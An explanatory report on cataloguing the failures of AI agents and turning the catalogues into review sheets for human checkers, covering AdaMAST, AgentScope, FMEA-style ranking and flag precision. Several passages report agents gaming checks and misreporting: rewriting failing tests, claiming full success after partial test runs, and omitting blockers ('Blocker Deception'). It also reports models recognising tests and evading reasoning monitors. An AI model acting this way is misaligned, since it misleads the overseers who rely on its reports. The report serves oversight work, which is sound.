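| It treats normal practice in the field as a flaw | 54 |
| It is too harsh or asks for work beyond the paper's scope | 46 |
| It says something is missing that is in the paper | 37 |
| It repeats what the other AI reviews say | 28 |
| It is vague or wordy and doesn't say what to change | 24 |

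Some of these failures are easy to check. One AI review criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that the paper describes the correction in lines 489 to 496. An editor who knows that AI reviews can make this mistake can search the paper for whatever the review says is missing.

Other entries require knowledge that a reviewer may not have. An AI review of a particle physics paper objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the analysis from the published information. That was true, but the scientist explained that the collaborations at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep this material internal. Someone from another field would probably have accepted the criticism. To catch this kind of failure, a reviewer needs a list of the field's customs or a colleague who knows them.

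In 28 of the comments about strengths, scientists praised the AI reviews for checking a paper's computer code, which human reviewers often have no time to do. An editor who knows this is less likely to dismiss a sound criticism of the code.

This approach catalogues faults that people can see in the output, so it misses any fault that every scientist overlooked. Comments were also optional, so the counts reflect what the scientists chose to mention, which may differ from what went wrong most often.

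### Why the commonest entry may not be the commonest failure

In the catalogue by Li and colleagues, the mix of failures depends heavily on the source of the cases. Failures of outside tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the records from papers. Planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub episodes and 8.1% of the records from papers. Li and colleagues warn that neither set of figures measures how often agents fail in these ways in actual use.

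One likely reason for the difference is that people report the failures they can see. A crash produces an error message, but a plan that leaves out a requirement may not produce one. Suppose crashes and silent errors are equally common, and users report half of the crashes but only one in 50 of the silent errors. About 96% of the reports would be about crashes. A list based on such reports would consist mostly of failures that reviewers would notice without it.

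Benchmarks have a different bias. Professional developers checked that the bug reports Liu and colleagues used were clear, so failures caused by vague requests are probably rarer there than in ordinary work. When people gave an agent everyday web tasks in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent's guesses about missing information were a major problem.

The rules of a test can also create failures. DeepSeek V3.1 failed three of Roig's tasks because it left out the full stop at the end of each copied line, which many users wouldn't mind. Some runs also failed because the tests allowed only 20 rounds of work. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may no longer have some of these weaknesses.

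The best source for a reviewer's catalogue is the work that reviewers receive. A team could read a random sample of it to estimate how common each failure is, and add complaints and incident reports to find rare failures. It should count the failures from each source separately, because only the random sample can show how often each failure happens.

### What developers need and what reviewers need

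Most of these catalogues are for developers, who want to know why a system failed so they can repair it. Similar symptoms can have very different causes. For example, a call to an outside tool may fail because the agent made up part of the request or because the service was down. Li and colleagues examined 771 GitHub episodes that occurred while agents were carrying out actions, and attributed 61% of them to something outside the agent. A single label for all "tool failures" would lead many developers to look for the fault in the wrong place, so the catalogue records the source of each failure separately from its type.

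Liu and colleagues also recorded causes separately, attributing about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the software environment. "Flawed reasoning" is nearly useless to a reviewer because it gives them no specific sign to look for. The same is true of several entries in Vinay (2025), *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, a list of 15 failure modes drawn from earlier research. One is overconfidence, in which a model states something false with authority. Because the text sounds right, the reader can't tell from it which statement to check.

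A reviewer needs a sign of failure that is visible in the output or the trace. The table describes four failures from these studies, with an entry for each audience.

| What happened | What a developer could change | What a reviewer could look for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent guessed the code for a region, found no matching records and reported 0 | Have the agent list the existing codes first | A result of 0 with no step that looked up the codes |
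| The company in the request wasn't in the database, so the agent used a similar one | Tell the agent what to report when a company is missing | A different company name in the search than in the request |
| The agent rewrote a failing test instead of fixing the code | Stop the agent from editing tests | Changes to the test files |
| An AI review said a paper lacked something it contained | Improve how the system handles long documents | The supposedly missing part, by searching the paper and its supplements |

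How strongly a sign suggests a fault depends on its details. In Roig's database tasks, 0 was sometimes the right answer, so a 0 alone is weak evidence of a fault. A 0 from an agent that never checked which codes exist is much stronger evidence.

A catalogue entry can become obsolete when developers fix the failure it describes. When DeepSeek V3.1 was instructed to examine the database first and to report 0 for a missing company, its success rate on one group of tasks rose from 53% to 88%. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the instructions didn't cover. A reviewer's list for this agent should then drop the entry on company names and keep the one on order statuses.

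Knowing what causes a fault can still help reviewers when it indicates where the fault is likely. Kim, Yoon and colleagues think AI reviews overlook parts of a paper because the agent has to summarise what it has read when its context window fills up, and the summary loses details. If they are right, an editor should be most suspicious of an AI review's claim that a paper lacks something when the paper is long and has many supplementary files.

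## Building and applying a catalogue with language models

Liu and colleagues spent about 720 hours building their catalogue by hand, and a team has to redo much of that work whenever the model, the tools or the task changes. Language models read traces far faster. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used language models to build a catalogue from 3,211 failed debates between agents and label every debate with it, for less than $25 in model fees.

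Models can draft a usable catalogue. They are less reliable at labelling individual runs, especially with the specific labels that would help a reviewer most.

### How AdaMAST derives a catalogue from one system

A list written in advance, such as the 14 failure modes of MAST, can't name the failures of a role that exists in only one system. It also can't cover every failure that takes knowledge of the task to recognise. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, therefore present AdaMAST, which derives a separate catalogue from each system's own traces. Several of them also worked on MAST. The process runs roughly as follows:

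1. A language model reads a sample of traces and describes the task, its terms and its common errors.
2. The model works out which roles the agents play, such as solver or checker. A simple program also searches the traces for signs of trouble, such as cut-off text, loops and tool errors.
3. Models propose named failure codes, each with a definition and the evidence that would reveal it.
4. Models merge duplicates, reject codes that no trace supports and look for gaps.
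5. Four models test the draft on traces that played no part in writing it.

Every code belongs to one of three levels, depending on where a developer would make the repair.

| Level | What a developer would repair | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software that runs the agents | The run ends before the task is complete |
| Role | One agent's job, or one phase of a single agent's work | The agent runs only some of the tests and reports overall success |
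| Domain | The agent's knowledge of the task | A calculation breaks a law of physics |

The levels are fixed, but the codes within them depend on the system. The catalogue for a team of competitive programming agents had 25 codes, 13 of them about roles. The catalogue for a simpler mathematics system, which had no distinct roles, contained no role codes. Across 203 catalogues, the median length was 20 codes.

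Catalogues for different domains had little in common. Across six domains, two catalogues shared on average 14% of the distinct codes in their combined lists. With that overlap, two lists of 20 codes would share only about five of 35 distinct codes. When the researchers reduced the codes to broad themes, such as looping or breaking the required format, the overlap rose to 50%. Some of the difference may come from how the models divided and named the failures, since two attempts at the same system could also produce different lists.

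### The consistency test

In the final step, the four models label five traces per round. They look for errors separately, keep those that at least two of them found, and assign each error to a level and then to a code. They also discuss their disagreements. The catalogue passes if the average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and the codes cover at least 70% of the failures. Otherwise the models merge, add or redefine codes and try again, for up to five rounds.

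This is an automated version of what Ana and Ben did with the apartment searches, but it is easier to pass in some ways. The kappa measures agreement on the broad area of a failure, not on the exact code. Five traces are very few, and a draft that fails gets another chance on new traces. Cemri and colleagues say the test shows only that annotators can apply the catalogue consistently, not that the codes are correct.

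### Comparison with experts' labels

To check correctness, the AdaMAST paper uses TRAIL, a set of agent traces in which four software engineers labelled the errors using 20 categories written by hand. The comparison covers 117 traces of agents answering questions that require research and tools. AdaMAST derived its 29 codes without access to the engineers' labels.

Four models then labelled the traces, once with TRAIL's categories and once with AdaMAST's codes. To compare the results with the experts' labels, Cemri and colleagues grouped all the labels into three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's codes. This is a good result for AdaMAST, because the experts had used TRAIL's categories, which should have given TRAIL an advantage.

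The paper's headline figure is higher, at 0.725. For that figure, the models also had to point to the passage that showed each error, and they discussed their labels. However, the 0.725 counts a label only if two of the four models assigned it, while the 0.682 requires only one. The full procedure raises kappa from 0.682 to 0.761 if one model is enough, and from 0.500 to 0.725 if two must agree.

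Reviewers need more specific labels than these three areas. On TRAIL's 20 specific categories, the models did much worse.

| Cohen's kappa | Three broad areas | 20 specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of models | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Between each model and the experts | 0.54 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.33 |

The models agreed with each other on the specific categories about twice as well as they agreed with the experts. The models weren't necessarily wrong every time they differed from the experts, because AdaMAST's codes divide up the failures differently and experts make mistakes too. But anyone who saw only the agreement between models would have trusted the labels far too much.

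### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Two models can agree because they make the same mistake. If both treat Highland Park as a neighbourhood of Detroit, for example, both will label the search that led to 10 Ferris St as sound. They could make this mistake on every such search and reach a kappa of 1 without finding the fault.

*Taxi* (2026), a tool for searching large collections of agent runs, gives an idea of how common shared mistakes are. Four agents, each built on a different model, judged whether the same 2,737 warnings from a code security scanner were real. All four were wrong about 574 of them. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have been wrong on about 120.

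Agreement between models is even harder to interpret when they discuss their labels, because one model may adopt another's label. Discussion can help, as it did in the TRAIL comparison, where it also brought the models closer to the experts. But a team can tell whether it helped only by comparing the labels with people's judgments.

Low agreement is more informative than high agreement, because two conflicting labels can't both be right. Pitre and colleagues had a model check about 300 debates twice for "premature consensus", where agents settle on an answer too early, using almost the same definition each time. The two runs agreed on 81.2% of the debates, with a kappa of 0.62. A team can repeat its labelling in this way as an easy first check, then rewrite the definitions that produce low agreement.

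What the people checked also matters. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.95 between a model and human judges. That figure measures agreement on scores for the agents' outputs. It does not measure the accuracy of the labels that a model gave to the reasons for failure in the same study.

### What the codes have been used for

No human reviewer used AdaMAST's codes in any of the experiments. Software used them to redesign agents and to choose between several attempts at a task, and agents used them to check their own work.

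The self-checking experiment comes closest to review. A coding agent working on 50 reported bugs stopped at three points to look for problems in its work. It fixed 25 bugs without these checks, 30 when it criticised its work in free text, 34 when it checked for MAST's failure modes and 35 when it checked for AdaMAST's. Checking for named failures helped more than open-ended criticism, but the agent fixed only one more bug with the tailored list than with the general one.

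AdaMAST's advantage was larger when software used the codes to redesign agents for mathematics. Agents redesigned with AdaMAST solved 91.9% of 655 new problems, compared with 89.5% for MAST and 87.9% for free-text feedback. Each figure comes from a single run of the redesign process.

For a team that has no catalogue yet, an existing general list may therefore be a reasonable start. It is unknown how much a tailored list adds for people. They may benefit more than agents do, because specific codes help them decide where to look, or less, because they have to learn 20 or 30 codes.

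### Diagnosing failures from structured summaries

A language model can easily lose track of details in a long trace. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a program meant to avoid this by breaking the diagnosis into smaller questions.

AgentScope first turns the trace into a list of steps, each with the same fields, such as its purpose, the action taken and any sign of missing information. It then checks for ten types of failure, including loops, ignored instructions and actions that don't match their stated purpose. To check for a mismatch, a model receives only a step's purpose and action and judges whether they match. If an agent's stated purpose was to search Detroit and it then searched Highland Park, this check could reveal the mismatch without anyone reading the whole trace. Finally, a model picks the failure that best explains the bad result.

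For most of their tests, the team took successful runs, inserted one failure into each, and checked the resulting 303 traces by hand. The table compares AgentScope with a model that read the whole trace at once. Neither had the correct solution to the task.

| Model | Method | Right type of failure | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Whole trace at once | 20.6% | 2.8% |
| | AgentScope | 43.6% | 30.0% |
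| GPT-5.1 | Whole trace at once | 18.2% | 3.6% |
| | AgentScope | 45.9% | 31.4% |

AgentScope more than doubled the share of correctly identified failure types but still got more than half wrong. The measure was generous, because a diagnosis counted as right if any of the predicted types was correct. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope located the failure to within three steps 54.1% of the time.

The advantage mostly disappeared when GPT-5.1 diagnosed failures that nobody had inserted on purpose. On 184 traces labelled by people, AgentScope found the exact step about a quarter of the time, no more often than the best simpler method. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which usually mark the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. A reviewer may want the first mistake to see where the run started to go wrong, or the most damaging one to see what to correct.

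Pitre and colleagues also found that models have trouble with whole traces. They asked several models to label entire debates, and the results varied widely between models and labels, and were especially weak for specific labels. The models struggled to follow evidence through the debate and to judge whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

Their own method did much better. A model first condensed each debate into a card listing how the agents' answers changed, what went wrong in each round, and the supporting evidence. Models then matched the problems on the card to labels, and could leave a problem unmatched. The team compared the results with labels that people had agreed on for 200 failed debates, using the F1 score:

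F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here precision is the share of the model's labels that people also assigned, and recall is the share of people's labels that the model also assigned. The F1 score was 0.91 for the six broad categories and 0.84 for specific labels.

These scores look far better than AgentScope's, but some labels were so common that they were easy to get right. For example, the models labelled 94.9% of the failed debates as containing a failure to correct an error. Based on the study's counts, a program that assigned the five most common broad categories to every debate without reading it would score about 0.77. The score of 0.91 is clearly better, but it doesn't show that the method would recognise a rare failure.

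### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Automatic labelling with a short fixed list tends to put many different failures under one heading. In UniACE, a model sorted failed runs into six categories. "Reasoning deficit" accounted for 52.1% of the labels for Gemini 3 Flash, 49.2% for GPT-5 mini and 71.6% for Qwen3-235B.

In one case from the same study, an agent had to name the richest person, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It correctly identified the country as China, but the search engine returned an outdated summary naming Zhong Shanshan, and the agent gave that name instead of the correct answer, Zhang Yiming. A reviewer would need a prompt to check the source's date, and the label "reasoning deficit" doesn't include one.

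*ProbeAgent* (2026), a tool that groups failures by detailed descriptions, has the opposite problem. One description covers agents that must deliver a file in a certain format but keep researching until the run ends and never create it, which is specific enough to check. But the tool split 264 failures that would all be "incomplete" on a fixed list into 163 groups, and its largest group for any type of failure had only 11 failures. Reviewers can't learn that many groups, so someone still has to merge the ones they would check in the same way.

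Some failures are so common that a label for them can't help a reviewer choose which runs to examine. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 runs of agents doing research tasks. It lists overclaiming as an established failure in 78.1% of the runs and circular validation in 69.0%. For failures this frequent, a standing instruction to compare every conclusion with its results would be more useful than labelling most of the reports.

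### From a label to a flag

An automatic label can be shown to reviewers as a flag on the output. The flag is easier to check if it names the suspected fault and shows the passage that prompted it. For the apartment search, it might read: "The location may be wrong. The user asked for Detroit, but the search box contains 'Highland Park, MI'." A reviewer can check this in seconds, but if the flag only read "instruction not followed", they would have to read the whole trace.

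AdaMAST's output already contains such passages. In one case, it reported that agents had broken their instructions and quoted their final answer, "Please provide the problem statement." Anyone can see that this doesn't answer a mathematics problem. If the fault is a step the agent left out, no passage shows it directly, but the flag could quote the requirement and list where the program searched for the step.

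Flags resemble the model-written critiques that people checked in earlier experiments, and they carry the same risk that a reviewer will accept a false criticism. How often that risk arises depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. By Bayes' rule, precision depends on both how common the fault is and how well the flag works.

Take an invented fault that is present in 5% of outputs. A flag catches 70% of the cases and wrongly marks 10% of the sound outputs. Among 1,000 outputs:

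| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 flags are right, or about 27%. Most are false because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 19 to 1. If 20% of outputs had the fault, about 64% of flags from the same check would be right. If half did, as in many test sets, about 88% would be right. Precision measured on a test set full of failures can therefore be much higher than precision in everyday work.

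### How precise a flag has to be

Flags that are right 27% of the time may still be worth reading. If each takes one minute to check, a reviewer can check 130 flags in 130 minutes and find 35 faults, which is a little under four minutes per fault. Without flags, a reviewer who picked outputs at random would have to examine about 20 to find a faulty one.

As with the mazes, a check is worthwhile when the expected gain exceeds the effort. If a check takes two minutes and a missed fault takes an hour to repair, the flag needs to be right only about 3% of the time. If the check takes half an hour, the flag needs to be right half the time. Showing the relevant passage shortens the check, so even an imprecise flag can be worthwhile.

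This calculation assumes that reviewers keep checking. Cabrera and colleagues cautioned that people start to ignore constant warnings, and nearly three out of four flags in the example are false. To be right half the time while still catching 70% of the faults, the flag could mark at most about 3.7% of sound outputs.

False flags also add up across a catalogue. If each of 20 codes wrongly marks 10% of sound outputs, independently of the others, about 88% of sound outputs will get at least one false flag. Even at 1% per code, about 18% will. Similarly, in the debate study, a model that didn't know the outcome reported at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Many of these may have been real errors that the agents later corrected, but a reviewer who received a flag for each would have to look at almost every debate.

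Working through a list of codes can also bias a model towards finding fault. Cemri and colleagues asked two models to predict whether runs on mathematics problems had succeeded. The models did worse when they had to check the run against every code before answering, because they found real problems and then predicted failure even for runs that had succeeded.

### Which flags to keep

A team can reduce the number of flags by keeping only codes that are much more common in bad runs than in good ones. The table gives two examples from the debates and two from 150 runs of a coding agent, 51 of which failed to fix the bug.

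| Label | Share of failed runs | Share of successful runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debates: keeps a wrong framing after a correction | 60% | 8% | 7.5 |
| Debates: any reasoning error | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Coding: changes unrelated files or code | 22% | 1% | 21 |
| Coding: reports a partial test run as full success | 49% | 36% | 1.3 |

The fix had failed in 11 of the 12 runs flagged for unrelated changes, but the flag missed the other 40 of the 51 failed runs. The flag for partial test runs appeared in 61 runs, 36 of which had succeeded. The rate of 11 out of 12 rests on few cases, so the true rate could be a good deal lower. The ratio of 7.5 for the debates may also be too high, because the models that labelled the failed debates had access to the outcome.

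A flag with a low ratio can still be useful. An agent that reports a partial test run as full success has misled its reader even if the code works, and a reviewer may want to run the remaining tests. For this flag, the team should check how often the report was misleading rather than how often the fix failed.

To measure a flag's precision, people have to check a random sample of the flags from ordinary work. If 27 out of 100 are right, the true precision is probably between about 19% and 36%. Faults that the flag missed are harder to count. In the invented example, only 15 of the 870 outputs without a flag are faulty, so a sample of 100 would contain one or two. Planting known faults in some outputs is a quicker way to estimate how many the flag catches, provided the planted faults resemble real ones.

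## Choosing catalogue entries and writing the review sheet

A catalogue of 20 or 30 failure modes is too long to work through for every output, so the team has to choose a few entries and turn them into a review sheet, a short list of checks that a busy person will carry out.

The team can leave some entries off the review sheet. Reviewers can't look for "flawed reasoning", so that entry belongs only in the developers' copy. They also don't need to test whether links work, because a program can do that. Errors that a reviewer could spot in a single look, like the two kinds of location error in the apartment search, can share a check. Checking the remaining entries will usually still take more time than reviewers have, so the team has to rank them.

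### How engineers rank failures

Engineers use a method called failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. The US armed forces described a version of it in 1949, NASA's contractors were using it by the early 1960s, and Ford later brought it to the car industry. Engineers first list what each part of a system has to do, then write down how each part could fail, what could cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would notice.

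One row of a worksheet might cover a rubber seal in an aircraft's brakes. If the seal leaks, pressure in the main brake hose falls, the left wheel doesn't brake, and the aircraft may drift sideways on the runway. The row also records that the flight computer would show low brake pressure, and it includes a proposed remedy, such as a second, independent brake channel.

A team can start the same way with a web-research agent, which has to find the right pages, set the right filters, cover every relevant section and read the figures correctly. If the team asks how each of these steps could go wrong, it may find serious failures that are too rare to appear in the traces.

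Engineers then rate each failure, often from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The traditional method multiplies the ratings:

risk priority number = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

Critics object that the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no clear meaning. Suppose each step up the severity scale means ten times the loss, from $1 at rank 1 to $10,000 at rank 5. Each step up the frequency scale means ten times as many cases, starting from one output in 10,000 at rank 1. A failure with severity 5 and frequency 1 costs $1 per output on average, and one with severity 2 and frequency 3 costs ten cents. Severity times frequency is 5 for the $1 failure and 6 for the ten-cent failure, so if both are equally hard to detect,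 the ten-cent failure gets priority.

The US and German car industry associations dropped the product of the ratings from their joint handbook in 2019. Engineers who follow the handbook now look up each combination of ratings in a table, which gives a priority for action.

### What a minute of checking is worth

A review sheet needs a different calculation anyway. FMEA's third rating describes how hard a fault is to detect, but not how much a check would help or how long it would take. A team can estimate both and use real quantities instead of ranks:

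extra faults caught per minute = frequency of the fault × rise in detection rate ÷ minutes per check

In an invented example, a team audits 300 runs of a web-research agent and finds 75 faulty ones, with one fault each. For each common fault, the team then estimates how long a check takes and how much it raises the share of those faults that reviewers find.

| Fault | Runs out of 300 | Minutes per check | Rise in detection rate | Extra faults caught per 100 outputs | Extra faults caught per 100 minutes of checking |
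|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 30 | 1 | 50 points | 5 | 5 |
| Unsearched section | 20 | 2 | 30 points | 2 | 1 |
| Misread number | 15 | 0.5 | 40 points | 2 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | No check | – | – | – |

A wrong filter occurs in 10 of every 100 outputs. Checking for it raises the detection rate by 50 points, which catches 5 more of these faults, and takes 100 minutes per 100 outputs. Checking for unsearched sections catches 2 more faults per 100 outputs and takes 200 minutes. Checking for misread numbers also catches 2 more, but takes only 50 minutes. A reviewer with a minute and a half per output should therefore check the filter and the numbers, and skip the check for unsearched sections.

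FMEA could easily give the opposite order. The team might rate all three faults 3 for severity and 4 for frequency, and rate their difficulty of detection 5 for an unsearched section, 3 for a wrong filter and 2 for a misread number. The products are 60, 36 and 24, so the unsearched section ranks first. That ranking is still useful to a developer, because a fault that is serious and hard for people to find is a good one to fix in the agent, for example by making the agent list a site's sections before it answers.

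The frequencies are uncertain because they come from a sample of only 300 runs. The true rate is probably between 7% and 14% for wrong filters, 4% and 10% for unsearched sections, and 3% and 8% for misread numbers. Within these ranges, the section check always ranks last, but the number check could rank above the filter check. The rises in detection rate are even less certain because the team can only guess them until it has tried the checks on reviewers.

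A weak check may be worth keeping for some outputs. Suppose a quarter of the requests ask for a complete list or for the cheapest or largest item, and these account for 15 of the 20 unsearched sections. Checking only those requests takes 50 minutes per 100 outputs and catches 1.5 extra faults, or 3 per 100 minutes, which is three times the rate for checking every output. The sheet can then begin this check with "If the request asks for all, the most or the least of something".

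### How severity changes the order

So far, every missed fault has counted the same. To account for severity, the team can estimate how many minutes of later work a missed fault causes and multiply that by the number of extra faults the check catches. A check is worthwhile if 100 minutes of checking saves more than 100 minutes of later work.

| Cost of a missed fault | Filter check saves | Section check saves | Number check saves |
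|---|---|---|---|
| One hour for every fault | 300 min | 60 min | 240 min |
| Two hours for a misread number, one for the others | 300 min | 60 min | 480 min |
| Six hours for an unsearched section, one for the others | 300 min | 360 min | 240 min |

The section check isn't worth doing on every output if every fault wastes an hour. But it moves from last place to first if an unsearched section wastes six hours, perhaps because a client acts on an incomplete list of suppliers. The number check moves ahead of the filter check once a misread number does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a wrong filter.

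Some harms, such as an injury or a breach of the law, can't sensibly be converted into minutes. A team can include a fault that could cause such harm on the sheet whatever its score, as long as reviewers have a check that works.

### What the sheet itself can cost

A list can draw reviewers' attention away from faults that aren't on it. Only 3.3 outputs in 100 have an unlisted fault, so if the three-check sheet lowers the detection rate for these faults by 5 points, reviewers miss about 0.2 more of them per 100 outputs. The three checks together catch 9 more listed faults. The loss would cancel this gain only if an unlisted fault did more than 50 times as much harm as a listed one, which is possible if the rare faults are the dangerous ones.

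A shorter sheet leaves more faults unlisted. With only the filter and number checks, unsearched sections also count as unlisted, and the same 5-point drop means reviewers miss 0.5 faults per 100 outputs that they would otherwise catch. They then catch a net 6.5 extra faults in 150 minutes, compared with 8.8 in 350 minutes with all three checks.

Checks can also raise false alarms. In this example, 75 of every 100 outputs are sound. If the section check led reviewers to reject another 3% of these, they would turn down 2.25 extra sound outputs to catch 2 extra faults. Whether that is acceptable depends on what rejection involves. Rerunning a search takes little time, but withholding a correct report until after a deadline may do a lot of harm.

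### A finished entry

Cabrera and colleagues' requirements for warnings, that they be actionable, simple and significant, also suit a review sheet. The ranking deals with significance, and the wording has to do the rest. A finished entry for the wrong filter could read:

| Part | Text on the sheet |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | The agent searched with a wrong or missing filter. |
| Where to look | Write down each condition in the request, such as place, date and type. Open the results page that the answer came from and find the setting for each condition. Then read the first three results. |
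| If the fault is present | A condition has no setting, or its setting differs from the request. Example: the request says Detroit, but the location box contains "Highland Park, MI". Or the results don't fit the settings. |
| If the fault is absent | Every condition has a matching setting, and the first three results fit all of them. |
| What to do | If anything differs, correct it, search again and replace the answer. If the page won't open with its settings, write "not checked" and do the search yourself. |
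| Basis | 30 of 300 runs, October audit, agent version 4.1 |

A vague entry for the same fault would be "Check that the agent searched correctly". Someone reviewing 10 Ferris St could tick it off after reading only the agent's summary, because the entry doesn't mention the request or the search settings. The finished entry gives a short procedure, specific to this fault, for comparing the request with the search settings.

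Describing both the faulty and the sound case helps the entry's writer choose evidence that distinguishes them. "The agent explains its search clearly", for example, would fit either case.

The instruction to read the first three results is there in case a site shows the right setting but doesn't apply it. But three results are a small sample, and a filter the user never asked for could hide the best result without making any visible result look wrong. If the audits show that agents add such filters, the entry should also include an instruction to look for settings that don't match any condition in the request.

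Each addition takes time, though. If this entry takes two minutes instead of one, its yield falls from 5 to 2.5 extra faults per 100 minutes, which is lower than the number check's yield. The team should time a few reviewers before settling on the wording.

The "not checked" option matters because a reviewer who can choose only between "right" and "wrong" may tick "right" when the page won't load. A supervisor who sees many unchecked entries also learns that the display needs improving.

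### Looking beyond the list

Even if reviewers caught every listed fault, 10 of the 235 runs that passed (about 4%) would still be wrong. The sheet should include this figure because completing the sheet could make reviewers overconfident, as an incomplete list of diagnoses did with the medical students.

"Look for any other problems" is too general to help much. A more specific instruction could read:

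"About one faulty answer in eight has a fault that isn't on this sheet. Reread the request. Name one thing you haven't checked that would make this answer wrong, then check it. Write down what you checked."

No experiment described here has tested this wording, but the written replies give the team candidates for new entries. Reviewers could also answer before they see the listed checks, so that the list doesn't narrow their ideas. The team can try both orders.

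### Keeping the sheet up to date

A review sheet fits the version of the agent that the team audited, and versions change quickly. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol by mid-November (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two October 2026 updates that cover GPT-6 Luna. Each entry therefore needs the date of its audit as well as the model's name.

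The GPT-6.2 release shows why a team should look at each failure mode separately. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, has a page on this failure, which it calls "Blocker Deception".

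*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card's overview, in which both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. A team that looked only at this general result could have kept its old review sheet and missed the change that matters most to reviewers. If an agent leaves an obstacle out of its report, someone who reads only the report has no reason to look for it.

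OpenAI also reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The same model can therefore fail at different rates in different products, so an entry should name the product too.

After such a release, a team could add an entry, but it would be provisional because OpenAI's tests may not resemble the team's own tasks. The reviewer would look in the trace for error messages, missing files, login pages and searches that returned nothing. The fault is present if any of these blocked the work and the agent's report doesn't mention it.

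System cards can also suggest tests to try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Broken Search Tool" among its tests for deceptive behaviour towards users. A team with a web-research agent could switch off the search tool for a few tasks and read what the agent reports.

### Auditing again after a release

One way to compare two versions is to give both the same tasks. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it did this in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, an earlier model. A small team can save a few hundred ordinary requests and rerun them, though it has to work out the right answers again if the websites have changed.

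Ordinary requests are better for this than obvious tests. According to the overview that Mowshowitz discusses, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an audit made of artificial tasks will find too few faults. The overview also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which is a reason for reviewers to check pages, files and settings instead of the agent's stated reasoning.

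To continue the invented example, suppose the team audits 300 runs of a new version and finds 60 faults instead of 75. Wrong filters have fallen from 30 to 6, while unsearched sections and misread numbers are unchanged at 20 and 15. Another 12 runs have an unmentioned obstacle, and 7 have other faults. If the obstacle check takes a minute and raises detection by 50 points, the extra faults caught per 100 minutes are now:

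- misread number: 4
- unmentioned obstacle: 2
- wrong filter: 1
- unsearched section: 1

The filter check has dropped from the top of the list to joint last, although the agent is better overall. If a missed filter adds an hour of later work, the check now saves only 60 minutes of that work per 100 minutes of checking, so the team can stop doing it.

Retiring an entry means taking it off the sheet but keeping it in the catalogue, with the date, the version and the reason. The next auditors should still check for the fault, because it may return in a later version. Finding no cases in 300 runs doesn't rule out a rate of nearly 1%, so it may be worth keeping a dangerous fault on the sheet even after a clean audit.

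### Learning from faults found later

Some faults come to light only after a reviewer has accepted the output, perhaps through a customer's complaint. Since the 1980s the US Navy has used a formal cycle for failures in its equipment, in which staff report each failure on a standard form, find its cause, and correct it and check the correction. A team can do the same with missed faults by comparing each one with the completed sheet:

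- If the fault was listed and the reviewer skipped the check, the sheet may be too long or the page too hard to open.
- If the reviewer did the check and saw nothing wrong, the description of the sound case is probably too loose.
- If the reviewer wrote down the sign of the fault but accepted the output anyway, the entry needs a clearer instruction on what to do.
- If the fault wasn't listed, it goes into the catalogue, and the team looks for it in the next audit before deciding whether it deserves a check.

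The team also has to match each report to the right version. Early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, tasks that ended too soon and confusing responses. Keverenge reports that OpenAI believes some of these testers missed last-minute improvements to the models. If the team added entries based on such complaints, reviewers could be looking for faults in a version that nobody uses any more. But tasks that end too soon could leave sections unsearched, so the complaints would be a good reason to count again how often this happens in the released version.

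## Testing whether reviewers do better

A review sheet is based on guesses about how much each check helps, so a team should test it on reviewers before relying on it. No published study appears to have compared general explanations with failure-mode evidence for people reviewing agents' work. Zhang et al. and Grunde-McLaughlin et al. compared ways of displaying an agent's work, but did not compare lists of its likely failures.

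*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) reports the closest experiment. Twenty people, half of them software developers, saw information about a coding agent's failures in three forms, including the raw trace and an explanation written by a language model. They had to say how the agent had failed and propose a fix. Because they already knew it had failed, the results can't show which form helps people notice a failure.

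### Five groups of reviewers

A fair trial would randomly assign each reviewer to one of five groups. All reviewers would see the request and the output and could open the agent's trace.

| Group | What reviewers also get | Example for the apartment search |
|---|---|---|
| Output alone | Nothing | – |
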